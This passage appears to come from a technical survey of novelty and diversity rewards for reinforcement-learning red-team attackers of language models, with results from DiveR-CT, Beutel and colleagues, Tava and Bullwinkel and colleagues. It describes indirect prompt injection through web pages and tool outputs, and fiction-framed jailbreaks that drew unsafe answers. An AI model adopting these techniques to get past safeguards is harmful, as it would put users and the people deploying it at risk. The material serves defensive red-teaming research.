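(1/N) · Σ φ(x)·φ(x′) = φ(x)·μ

The archive affects the reward only through the vector μ, however many attacks it holds. The most novel attack is the one that points most directly away from μ. Adding an attack to a large archive barely moves μ, so the most rewarding direction stays nearly the same. Once an attacker has found a successful attack in that direction, the reward gives it little incentive to write anything else.

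The mean rule can also favour a copy over a new attack because reducing the archive to one vector hides the gaps in it. Suppose half the entries are copies of an attack with the vector (1, 0), and the other half are copies of one at (0, 1). Another copy of the first attack has an average similarity of 0.5 to the archive. A new attack halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71), has a similarity of 0.71 to every entry. The mean rule therefore gives the copy a reward of −0.5 and the new attack a lower reward of −0.71.

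The k-nearest-neighbour reward for any fixed attack also stops changing eventually, because its total drift is limited. A much-repeated attack can keep a high reward for the rest of training under the mean rule, but its reward settles at the floor under the k-nearest-neighbour rule. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general form of this decline, the problem of vanishing intrinsic rewards, in which exploration bonuses shrink with repeated visits. In red teaming, the decline is useful as long as it affects only attacks the attacker has already tried many times, but it becomes a problem if it reaches every attack worth writing.

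### Testing different values of k

Zhao and colleagues also measured variety of wording when they compared k = 1, k = 16 and the whole archive. The table shows those scores next to the two scores for variety of meaning given earlier. Each figure is an average with its standard error, and higher numbers mean more diversity in every column. The first column is 1 minus Self-BLEU, and the Vendi scores are rescaled.

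| Entries compared | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi, n-grams | Mean cosine distance | Vendi, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.837 ± 0.015 | 0.899 ± 0.071 | 0.388 ± 0.013 | 0.113 ± 0.001 |
| k = 16 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.014 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 |
| Whole archive | 0.792 ± 0.025 | 0.896 ± 0.055 | 0.411 ± 0.012 | 0.117 ± 0.009 |

The whole-archive version scored highest on mean cosine distance but worst on both measures of wording. Zhao and colleagues say that it increases cosine distance at the expense of other kinds of diversity, and they recommend k = 16. The pattern fits their explanation, but every difference between versions is less than twice its standard error.

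The nearest-neighbour rule accounts for only part of DiveR-CT's advantage over the curiosity-driven method. DiveR-CT also requires a minimum level of success instead of maximising the judge's score. At a success rate of about 69%, the curiosity-driven attacker had an embedding Vendi score of 0.084. A version of DiveR-CT that kept the success requirement but measured novelty against the whole archive scored 0.117, and switching it to the 16 nearest neighbours added only 0.006.

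The new rule contributed more when Zhao and colleagues added it before changing the objective. Adding the rule to the curiosity-driven method raised the Vendi score by 0.019. Changing the objective as well, which gives the full DiveR-CT method, raised the score by another 0.026 at a similar success rate. The change to the objective made the larger difference in either order.

The highest score under the mean rule is poor evidence of variety, because maximising the average distance can produce duplicates. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. Spreading the points evenly gives an average distance of 0.71. Placing four on each corner gives 0.91, the highest average possible, but leaves only four distinct points. Maximising the average pushes points to the edges and leaves the middle empty, much as the mean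 rule gives a copy a higher reward than an attack in the gap between two clusters.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this weakness matters for text too. Su and colleagues built series of datasets that varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each of 21 measures ranked the datasets correctly. The Vendi score did better than mean pairwise distance on all three kinds of variation when tested on Wikipedia sentences with the same small embedding model that DiveR-CT uses. They advise against using mean distance at all, although it performed better with a different embedding model.

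The Vendi score also has faults. In an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, moving one of three points on a circle farther from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. A 0.006 difference in Vendi score between two versions of DiveR-CT is therefore not strong evidence that one explores better than the other, even ignoring variation between seeds.

### Plots of the embeddings over time

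Zhao and colleagues also plotted how the attacks moved through the embedding space during training. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Each dot in the plot is the average embedding of the attacks from one training step, and a line shows the running average of all attacks up to that step. The curiosity-driven runs stretch mainly in one direction, while the DiveR-CT runs cover the plane more evenly.

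This is expected from the geometry of the mean rule. The line follows a two-dimensional projection of the archive's average vector, μ. If the attacker keeps writing attacks close to one outlier, the dots stay in that area and the line moves slowly towards them.

The plots are only indirect evidence of stagnation. Two dimensions leave out much of the variation in a 384-dimensional embedding. Each dot is also the average for a step, so it doesn't show how varied the attacks in that step were. A batch of attacks spread across the space could produce a dot in the middle. The plots also compare complete methods, so the change to the objective may explain some of the difference.

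In the groups of runs with the highest and lowest success rates, the average length of the curiosity-driven attackers' prompts levelled off towards the end of training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stagnation may be the cause. However, an attacker can write many different prompts of the same length, and average length was also flat under plain reinforcement learning, which has no novelty reward to stagnate.

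### How many different attacks fit

Even a rule that fully penalises repetition cannot reward novelty forever, because the embedding space has limited room. Vectors of length 1 lie on a sphere. If no two attacks have a similarity above 0.5, their vectors are at least 60° apart, so caps with a radius of 30° around each vector do not overlap. Each cap covers the same share of the sphere's surface, so only a finite number can fit. At most 6 such vectors fit on a circle, and 12 on a sphere in three dimensions.

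This also limits how often the attacker can earn a high novelty reward. Suppose the archive stores every attack and the reward is 1 minus the similarity to the closest entry. An attack then earns 0.5 or more only if it is at least 60° from every earlier attack. All attacks that earn this much are therefore at least 60° from one another, and only a limited number of such attacks fit on the sphere. With k = 16, the corresponding reward is −0.5 or higher. An attack can earn this with up to 15 earlier attacks closer than 60°, which raises the limit by at most a factor of 16.

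The limit can be very large in high dimensions. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018) proves that the number of vectors at least 60° apart grows at least as fast as d^(3/2) · (2/√3)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. A simple volume argument gives an upper bound that grows roughly as 2^d. For the 384 dimensions of DiveR-CT's embeddings, (2/√3)^d alone is about 10^24, and 2^d is about 10^115. An attacker that writes 512,000 attacks could not come close to filling such a space.

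The exact limit is unknown. *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2021) notes that the best known upper and lower bounds are still exponentially far apart. The limit depends heavily on how different the attacks must be. If every pair must have a similarity of 0 or less, at most 768 vectors fit in 384 dimensions.

Real texts occupy much less of the space than these figures suggest. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages with several models. They estimated the embeddings' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions needed to describe how they vary. The estimates ranged from about 11 to 81, although some of the embeddings had thousands of entries. For E5-small, whose embeddings have 384 entries like those in DiveR-CT, the estimates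 were 38 and 42, depending on the prompt.

Rewordings of a single text vary in even fewer directions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote a text from PubMed, a database of medical research. The embeddings of the rewritten texts had 768 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 to 21 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, increasing with the sampling temperature. An attacker that mostly rewords a few successful prompts may be exploring a similarly low-dimensional region.

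In so few dimensions, a single training run could reach the limit. Mathematicians have proved that at most 240 vectors can all be 60° or more apart in 8 dimensions, and at most 196,560 in 24. Both numbers are below the 512,000 attacks of a DiveR-CT run. They illustrate the scale but are not estimates of the number of possible attacks, because texts with an intrinsic dimension of 24 need not spread over a whole sphere. If every successful attack were within 30° of one central attack, for example, no two could be more than 60° apart.

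The size of the region where attacks succeed depends on the target. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) divides the space of possible attacks into a grid and records which cells contain successful attacks. Of the cells its search explored, 93.9% contained successes against Llama-3-8B and 64.3% against GPT-OSS-20B. None did against GPT-5-Mini after 15,000 queries. An attacker may keep finding different successful attacks against a weak target for a long time, but may quickly run out of them against a strong one or find none at all.

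A tester could look for signs of this limit by measuring the size of the largest set of attacks in the archive that are all more than a chosen distance from one another. *How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this count for collections of molecules. In tests on 10,000 compounds, it tracked the number of types of biological activity in a collection better than average distance did. If the count for successful attacks stopped rising during training, the attacker might have filled the region or stopped exploring, and the count alone would not show which. Computing it exactly is also impractical for large archives.

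If the attacker fills the region, every successful attack it can write has close neighbours in the archive, so these attacks all earn novelty rewards close to the floor. Subtracting the average reward then removes nearly all of the novelty term from comparisons among successful attacks, and the program no longer favours the more novel ones.

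## Learning from a reward that keeps moving

When the novelty reward falls, the effect on the attacker depends on what the training program compares each reward with. Suppose three attacks have total rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the archive then fills with similar attacks until each reward has fallen by 0.3.

| | First attack | Second attack | Third attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward before the fall | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
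| Reward after the fall | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| After the fall, minus the group's average of 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| After the fall, minus an old estimate of 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

Group-relative methods, such as the one Tava uses, subtract the group's average reward from each reward. If every reward in the group falls by the same amount, so does the average, and the advantages don't change. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't affect this, because a uniform fall leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

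Other methods train a second network to predict the reward, then subtract that prediction, called a value estimate. If the estimate is still 0.8, all three attacks earn less than predicted, so the update lowers the probability of each one, including the best.

With enough samples, this error would cancel out. For any constant b, the average of b · ∇log π(x) over the attacker's own attacks is zero, because the probabilities of all attacks add up to 1. But a batch contains only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks. An estimate that is too high lowers the probability of the attacks in the batch and raises the probability of all others, good or bad, which makes learning noisier.

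An estimate that tracks a steadily falling reward stays above the reward. If the reward falls by δ per update and each update closes a fraction α of the gap between the estimate and the reward, the gap settles at δ/α. With δ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the estimate stays 0.1 too high.

Rewards rarely fall by the same amount for every attack. If the attacker has been repeating only the first attack, the rewards might become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting the group average now gives 0, +0.1 and −0.1, so the second attack overtakes the first. Subtracting the average therefore removes the part of the fall that all attacks share and keeps the differences that discourage repetition.

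### Old bonuses in value estimates and replay buffers

Stale estimates do more harm when the learner uses them to choose its actions, as in tasks with many steps. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, describe two problems. An exploration bonus starts high and falls with experience, so the learner needs more data to estimate a changing target. The early bonuses also persist in the estimate, which can make the learner explore too much or oscillate between neighbouring states.

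A common novelty bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. After 100 visits, the average bonus so far is 0.186, but the next bonus is only 0.0995. A learner that relies on the average therefore predicts nearly twice the bonus it will receive.

Morere and Ramos propose learning two value functions, Q for the task and U for exploration, and combining them only when choosing an action:

D(s, a) = Q(s, a) + κ · U(s, a)

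Here, s is the state, a is the action and κ is the weight on exploration. The falling bonus no longer distorts Q, and the designer can change κ, or set it to zero, without retraining. Splitting the reward is even easier in red teaming. The judge's score has to be estimated because the target's answer is uncertain, but the program can calculate an attack's current novelty directly from the archive.

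Replay buffers are another source of outdated rewards. A replay buffer stores past attempts with their rewards so that the learner can train on them again. The attack from the earlier example always succeeds and has a similarity of 0.2 to every other archive entry. It receives a reward of 1.8 on its first appearance, and the buffer stores that value. Once the archive contains 16 copies of the attack, the 16-neighbour rule gives it only 1.0.

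The program can avoid this by recalculating the novelty reward whenever it replays an attack. It should leave the attack's own copy in the archive, because the attacker needs to learn what it would earn by writing the same attack again. Methods that train only on the latest batch and then discard it largely avoid the problem.

### Making the archive visible

Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, argue that such a reward appears to move only because the learner can't see what determines it. Their example is a task that gives different rewards on odd and even steps. If the learner can't tell which kind of step it is on, the reward seems to change unpredictably, and no fixed policy is optimal. Once it can tell, the reward is a fixed function of what it sees.

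Their method, SOFE, applies this to exploration bonuses. It gives the learner the bonus's sufficient statistics, the quantities that fully determine the bonus. For a bonus of β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β is a weight, these are the visit counts for all states. Although a state's bonus changes over time, it is fixed for any given table of counts. The method also requires that the new statistics depend only on the old ones and the latest step. Counts meet this condition because each step adds 1 to a single entry.

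This also keeps the rewards in the replay buffer correct, because each stored record includes the counts at the time and its reward still matches the situation it describes. But the learner has to handle many more possible states. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are better at generalising across a larger set of states than at following a moving reward.

In red teaming, the archive is the hidden part of the state. It is easier to make visible under the mean rule, the one that stagnates, because a program could summarise it with just the average embedding and the number of entries. For the 384-dimensional embeddings in DiveR-CT, that is 385 numbers. The k-nearest-neighbour rule allows no such summary, because any entry could be a close neighbour of some future attack.

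E3B, an exploration method that Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested, may offer a compromise. Its bonus is φᵀC⁻¹φ, where φ is the attack's embedding and C is the sum of φφᵀ over past entries. An attack with n copies in the archive earns 1/(1 + n) if C starts as the identity matrix, φ has length 1, and the embeddings of all other entries are perpendicular to φ. The bonus falls quickly with repetition, but C stays the same size as the archive grows.

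### Results in mazes and DeepSea

Creus Castanyer and colleagues first tested SOFE on 32 × 32 mazes. In one, the agent received a task reward only for reaching a goal, which took 75 coordinated moves. They compared four learning algorithms, with six random seeds each. Without an exploration bonus, no agent reached the goal during training. When visit counts served as both a bonus and an input, agents trained with three of the algorithms reached it almost every time, but none of the three did so when the counts served only as a bonus. One of the three used a memory network that could in principle have learned to count visits, but it did better when it received the counts as an input.

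They also gave trained agents a false table of counts that marked every location but one as visited. The agents headed for the remaining location, which shows that they used the table to decide where to go.

DeepSea is a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and chooses between left and right. Each move right carries a small penalty. Only an agent that goes right every time reaches the goal and earns 1, so the best possible total after penalties is 0.99. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, a 2021 method that trains one policy to explore and another to perform the task. The table gives average rewards with one standard deviation for five grid sizes. A2C, PPO and DQN are standard learning algorithms.

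| Method | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeRL, A2C | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.65 ± 0.23 | 0.42 ± 0.16 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.09 ± 0.08 |
| SOFE, A2C | 0.94 ± 0.19 | 0.45 ± 0.31 | 0.11 ± 0.25 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.09 |
| DeRL, PPO | 0.61 ± 0.20 | 0.92 ± 0.18 | −0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.63 ± 0.27 | −0.01 ± 0.01 |
| SOFE, PPO | 0.77 ± 0.29 | 0.67 ± 0.33 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.09 ± 0.23 |
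| DeRL, DQN | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.95 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.10 ± 0.10 |
| SOFE, DQN | 0.97 ± 0.29 | 0.78 ± 0.21 | 0.70 ± 0.28 | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 0.42 ± 0.33 |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues emphasise that SOFE has the best score on each of the three largest grids. But when both methods used the same learning algorithm, DeRL scored higher in 8 of the 15 comparisons, including four of the five with A2C. SOFE's two largest gains came with DQN, the only one of the three algorithms that uses a replay buffer. This fits the explanation about stale rewards but can't confirm it, because the comparison doesn't include DQN with an ordinary count bonus.

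The last experiments used images as input, so the learner had to use E3B's approximate measure of novelty instead of exact counts. E3B could already solve MiniHack, a game with six connected rooms. In Procgen-Maze, where the layout and appearance change every episode, the agent reached the goal consistently only when it also received the matrix C or its diagonal. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, again with six seeds.

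### Attacks as bandits whose payoffs fall

A single-prompt attack against a fixed target changes only the archive and, through training, the attacker, whereas a move in a maze determines where the agent can go next. Choosing attacks is therefore closer to a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and receives a reward for each choice. In *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017), each arm's average payoff stays level or falls every time the learner uses it.

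A learner that knows the current rewards gains nothing by planning ahead in this problem. Levine and colleagues prove this by taking any plan that at some step skips the arm with the highest current reward. They insert that arm at that step, delay the later choices by one step, and drop the last choice. Because rewards never rise, the inserted choice yields at least as much as the dropped one. Repeating this change turns any plan into the greedy one, which always takes the highest current reward, without reducing the total.

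Estimating the payoffs is the difficult part. In one simulation, one arm always pays 0.5 on average, and the other pays 1 for its first 7,500 uses and 0.4 after that. The second arm's average over its whole history would not fall below 0.5 until a learner had used it 45,000 times, but the simulation lasts only 30,000 rounds. In all 100 runs, an algorithm that averages only recent payoffs beat a standard one that uses the full history.

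This difficulty is manageable when the number of arms is fixed. Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, compare the arms' average rewards over windows of increasing length and discard any arm that looks clearly worse in any window. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's regret (the total reward lost relative to the best strategy) grows as √(KT) for K arms and T rounds, the same rate as when payoffs never change.

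An attacker has far more possible prompts than it could ever try, and in that situation falling payoffs do make the problem harder. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), in *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, study an unlimited supply of arms whose starting payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, where each use lowers an arm's payoff by at most ρ. They prove that worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as the larger of ρ^(1/3) · T and √T, and they give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound.

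A rough calculation explains the cube root. Finding an arm within δ of the best takes about 1/δ tries, and the arm stays that good for about δ/ρ uses. The average loss per round is therefore about δ + ρ/δ², and the two terms balance when δ = ρ^(1/3). In the earlier example with 16 neighbours, each copy lowered the reward by 0.05, so ρ = 0.05 and the loss per round is on the order of 0.37, compared with 0.0014 for constant payoffs over 512,000 rounds. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show why an attacker with a fast-falling novelty reward has to keep searching for new attacks.

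All three papers assume that using one arm leaves the others unchanged, but an archived attack also lowers the novelty of its neighbours. Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023), in *Linear Bandits with Memory*, allow for this. Their example is music: a rock song reduces the listener's appetite for more rock and, to a lesser extent, for pop. In their model, an action a has an expected reward of

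⟨a, (I + Σ aₛaₛᵀ)^γ θ⟩

The sum covers the last m actions and is the same kind of matrix that E3B uses. Here θ is an unknown vector of preferences, I is the identity matrix, and a negative γ means rewards fall with use. Clerici and colleagues prove that always taking the highest current reward can now lose a constant amount per round forever, even if the learner is given θ.

The archive can have the same effect. Suppose three attacks have the vectors (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1), and a judge scores the middle one 1 and the other two 0.95. Under the single-most-similar rule, all three start with a novelty reward of 1. A greedy attacker writes the middle one first and earns 2. This lowers the novelty reward of the other two to 0.29, so they earn 1.24 each, for a total of 4.48. Writing the outer two first earns 1.95 for each and then 1.29 for the middle one, for a total of 5.19. A tester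 ends up with the same three attacks either way, so the lower reward doesn't mean worse coverage. If the attacker could write only two, the greedy order would give worse coverage, because its pair is much less varied.

Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, show that greedy choice can also fail when the reward is a nonlinear function of the score, such as the probability of a click. They also improve the regret guarantee for the linear model from order T^(3/4) to order √T. Their analysis treats a block of actions as one joint decision, because the learner chooses the whole block before receiving any feedback. Attackers that write a batch between updates are in a similar position. However, the guarantees do not carry over to an append-only archive, because they assume that each action's effect ends after m rounds.

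The bandit results suggest that SOFE would help an attacker less than it helps an agent in a maze. An attacker that could see a summary of the archive could switch to a new attack immediately instead of waiting for training to change its weights. But an append-only archive never returns to an earlier state, so the attacker would always face an archive it had not seen before. Some of the maze experiments reset the counts every episode, which let the agent practise from the same starting point many times.

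### An attacker that sees its recent attempts

Beutel and colleagues used a short history that resets in this way. Their attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, a message reports whether the attack succeeded and, if its diversity score is below 0.5, states that it was too similar to earlier ones. The message then requests a different attack. The attacker can see all its earlier attempts at that goal and the feedback on them.

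The reward for each attempt is the product mentioned earlier:

R = R_success × R_example × R_diversity × R_length

R_success is the judge's score. R_example measures similarity to a sample attack for the goal and applies only to the first attempt, to keep attacks on different goals from converging. R_diversity applies to later attempts. It compares each one with the most similar earlier attempt in the sequence, then rescales the result as described earlier. R_length falls from 1 to 0.5 as attacks get longer, because the attacker could otherwise make its attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

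In the full version, Beutel and colleagues first remove the batch's goal directions from each embedding φ(x), so the diversity term compares only style. They do this by subtracting φ(x)·P, where P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ and the columns of Q span those directions.

The experiments covered two tasks, with three training runs for each version of the method. The first task was indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's output and the target follows it instead of the user's request. The attacker trained on 4,664 examples with web pages and was tested on 1,102 with the output of software functions. The tables give averages over ten attempts per goal, along with the variation between training runs. Both diversity columns are average cosine distances, and the second uses embeddings with the goal removed.

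| Prompt injection | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Single-step training | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
| Multi-step training | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step, style only | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The second task was to draw unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo, with 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. It also included plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity-driven method.

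| Unsafe answers | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Single-step training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Multi-step training | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Multi-step, style only | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

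Style diversity on the second task improved most clearly, from 0.31 with single-step training to 0.48 with the full method. In prompt injection, the trained attackers differ in diversity by no more than the variation between runs.

Much of the variety on the second task did not come from pursuing different goals. The success rates above count any unsafe answer, but when Beutel and colleagues counted only answers that met the specific goal, the rate was 15% for single-step training and 3% for the multi-step versions. The attackers had mostly learned to satisfy a general classifier of unsafe content and ignore the goal.

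Beutel and colleagues' procedure has much the same effect as SOFE, although they present it only as a way to get more varied attacks. The diversity reward depends on the earlier attempts in the sequence, which the attacker can see. The same attack after the same history therefore earns the same diversity reward throughout training, except for differences due to the rescaling and the goal directions, which depend on the rest of the batch.

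Seeing the history does not by itself make an attacker's attempts more varied. In the tests, all the attackers made ten attempts in sequence and were asked for something different, but only those with multi-step training became more varied from one attempt to the next. The experiments don't include an attacker that earned the diversity reward without seeing its history, so the effect of seeing the history can't be isolated.

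The method is also greedy. Each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, so the attacker has no incentive to choose a first attack that leaves room for later ones. Beutel and colleagues suggest planning across attempts as future work.

### Exploring with one model and keeping another

Because the novelty reward disrupts learning, another approach trains the final model without it. DeRL did this with two policies. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, apply the idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. In their method, ExpDis, an explorer model trains with a novelty reward that it earns only for correct solutions. A filter then keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 in total. A second model, the student, starts from the same weights as the explorer, learns to imitate these solutions, and then trains with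 a reward for correctness alone.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five benchmarks. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems a model solves in one try, and pass@64 is the percentage it solves at least once in 64 tries. DAPO is a group-relative reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 |
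| DAPO with a novelty reward | 45.1 | 74.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 |
| ExpDis, several rounds and explorers | 51.8 | 83.0 |

Each trained model had the same budget of 300 updates. Adding a novelty reward directly to DAPO slightly lowered both scores and brought performance on tests of general knowledge and reasoning below the starting model's level, a loss that ExpDis avoided.

The main experiments measure novelty by how badly a small network predicts the features of a solution. Punjwani and Goldblum also tried rewarding a solution's average distance to its 16 nearest neighbours among the 4,096 most recent correct solutions, which is similar to the rule in DiveR-CT. One round with this reward gave a pass@1 of 47.4, still higher than DAPO's.

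On one benchmark, removing either the filter or the final training on correctness lowered the full method's score from 52.8 to about 49.8, slightly below DAPO's 50.1. Even with the explorer and student separated, too much weight on novelty can make the student's answers less varied. At the highest novelty weight, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than the starting model's 8.9.

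Two other methods from 2026 separate the exploring model from the final model less completely. R²PO adds an extra output layer for exploration and removes it after training. ICE uses instructions to make the model explore, then trains it to produce the successful results without those instructions. In both methods, the exploring and final models share weights. Punjwani and Goldblum keep the weights separate so that damage from exploration cannot spread to the final model.

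None of these experiments involved red teaming, and the filter would need to change for it. Keeping only the shortest solution to each problem may be enough to teach a student mathematics, but a tester wants many different attacks for each goal, and this filter would discard most of those the explorer found. The final stage could also undo the gains, since training on success alone narrowed Tava's attacker within 24 updates. A tester who needs only a collection of attacks can skip training the student and keep the explorer's successful attacks.

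## How exploration collapses

An attacker trained with a novelty reward can still stop finding new weaknesses. Researchers use "collapse" for three different failures. The attacker may settle on one family of attacks that still work, it may keep writing varied prompts that no longer succeed, or the training run may break down and stop producing usable attacks. A tester needs to know which has happened, because a larger novelty reward may help an attacker that has narrowed but can make the other two failures worse.

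### Settling on one family of attacks

Exploration starts to narrow around whichever successful attack the attacker already writes most often. Each update increases that attack's share of the attacker's output, and a novelty reward that has stagnated does little to stop this.

The narrowing can also spread from one request to another, because the attacker uses the same weights for all of them. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found this in models trained to solve mathematics problems. On problems they had never solved, the trained models gave fewer distinct answers than the untrained model did in the same number of attempts. Training on those problems should not have caused this, because a group of answers that are all wrong gives no learning signal. An attacker may likewise lose variety on hard requests because it has narrowed on easy ones.

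Tava followed the process closely in three 12-round runs without a novelty reward. The attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, received two updates for each update of the target, Phi-4-mini. After every attacker update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside its training set. Tava tested these attacks on the original target so that changes in the target's defences would not affect the result. A run counted as less diverse if the mean distance between attacks on the same request was reliably below 75% of its starting value while the attacks had become more successful. No run met this test after four or eight rounds, but all three did after 12, when 58–85% of first attempts succeeded, compared with 0–4% before training.

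Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by comparing their embeddings with short descriptions. Attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the last update, this family made up 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other families made up 17–30% each. Mean distance did not reflect this difference, falling to 64% of its original value in the first run and 62% in the third.

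Part of the measured loss comes from length. Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and by the end the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long as at the start. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs kept 68–72% of their original distance, and all three confidence intervals extended above the 75% threshold. Tava also decided to stop at round 12 after seeing the narrowing, which may make the result look more certain than it is. The attackers almost certainly narrowed, but probably by less than the main figures indicate.

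Randomness in word choice can hide this kind of narrowing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the study Tava set out to reproduce, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three attackers against GPT-4.1, with one run each. The first had no entropy control. The second earned an entropy bonus on its first five tokens, where an attack's framing usually becomes clear. For the third, they rescaled each token's contribution to the update to keep entropy steady.

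| | No control | Entropy bonus | Entropy held level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety slightly and lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks and found that nearly all of those from the other two attackers were presented as research for a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also used documentaries and training courses, but it still set every request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

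The most direct sign of narrowing is therefore the share of successful attacks that belong to the most common family. Families can be defined by the method of attack, as in Tava's labels, or by the type of harm. *Active Attacks* gives an example of grouping by harm, in which an attacker's prompts vary in wording but all ask how to find someone's home address, so a safety classifier labels them all as privacy.

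### Varied attacks that stop working

Variety is easy to produce if success does not matter. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) points out that a random policy would have the highest diversity but a low success rate. In the paper's comparison of 10,000 prompts from each of several methods, the attacker with a novelty reward generally failed to combine variety with success against safety-trained targets, although it did moderately well against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

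Group-relative training can turn even a small novelty reward into the attacker's main objective. Suppose five attacks on the same request all fail, and their novelty rewards are 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. After the program subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages run from −1.4 to +1.4. They would be the same if the novelty weight were 0.01 instead of 1, because the division cancels the weight. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Wang, who describes this effect for extra rewards in general and finds that it makes agents collapse.

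This matters most early in training and against strong targets, when whole groups fail. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups carried a learning signal at first. About 4% of attacks succeeded, so in nearly all the other groups, every attack must have failed. If the reward had included novelty before the division, novelty alone would have determined the updates from those groups. Multiplying novelty by the judge's score prevents this only if failed attacks score exactly zero. If they all score 0.01, the division still enlarges the tiny differences in reward.

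Errors by the judge can have a similar effect. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable-GFlowNet* that toxicity classifiers give gibberish roughly random scores, for example between 0.2 and 0.3. If a meaningless prompt scores 0.25 for toxicity and 0.9 for novelty, its total reward is 1.15. A real attack that resembles earlier ones might score 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.2 for novelty, for a total of 1.1. The attacker then learns to write gibberish, and the novelty reward keeps the gibberish varied.

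A tester who measures diversity over all attacks will miss this failure, since the failed attacks raise the average. The tester can detect it by counting the distinct successful attacks in a fixed number of attempts, because that count falls when attacks stop working or become repetitive. Kwon and colleagues report such a count alongside the success rate. Their method found 134 unique attacks at a success rate of 92%, while the method it builds on found 17.

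### Training that breaks down

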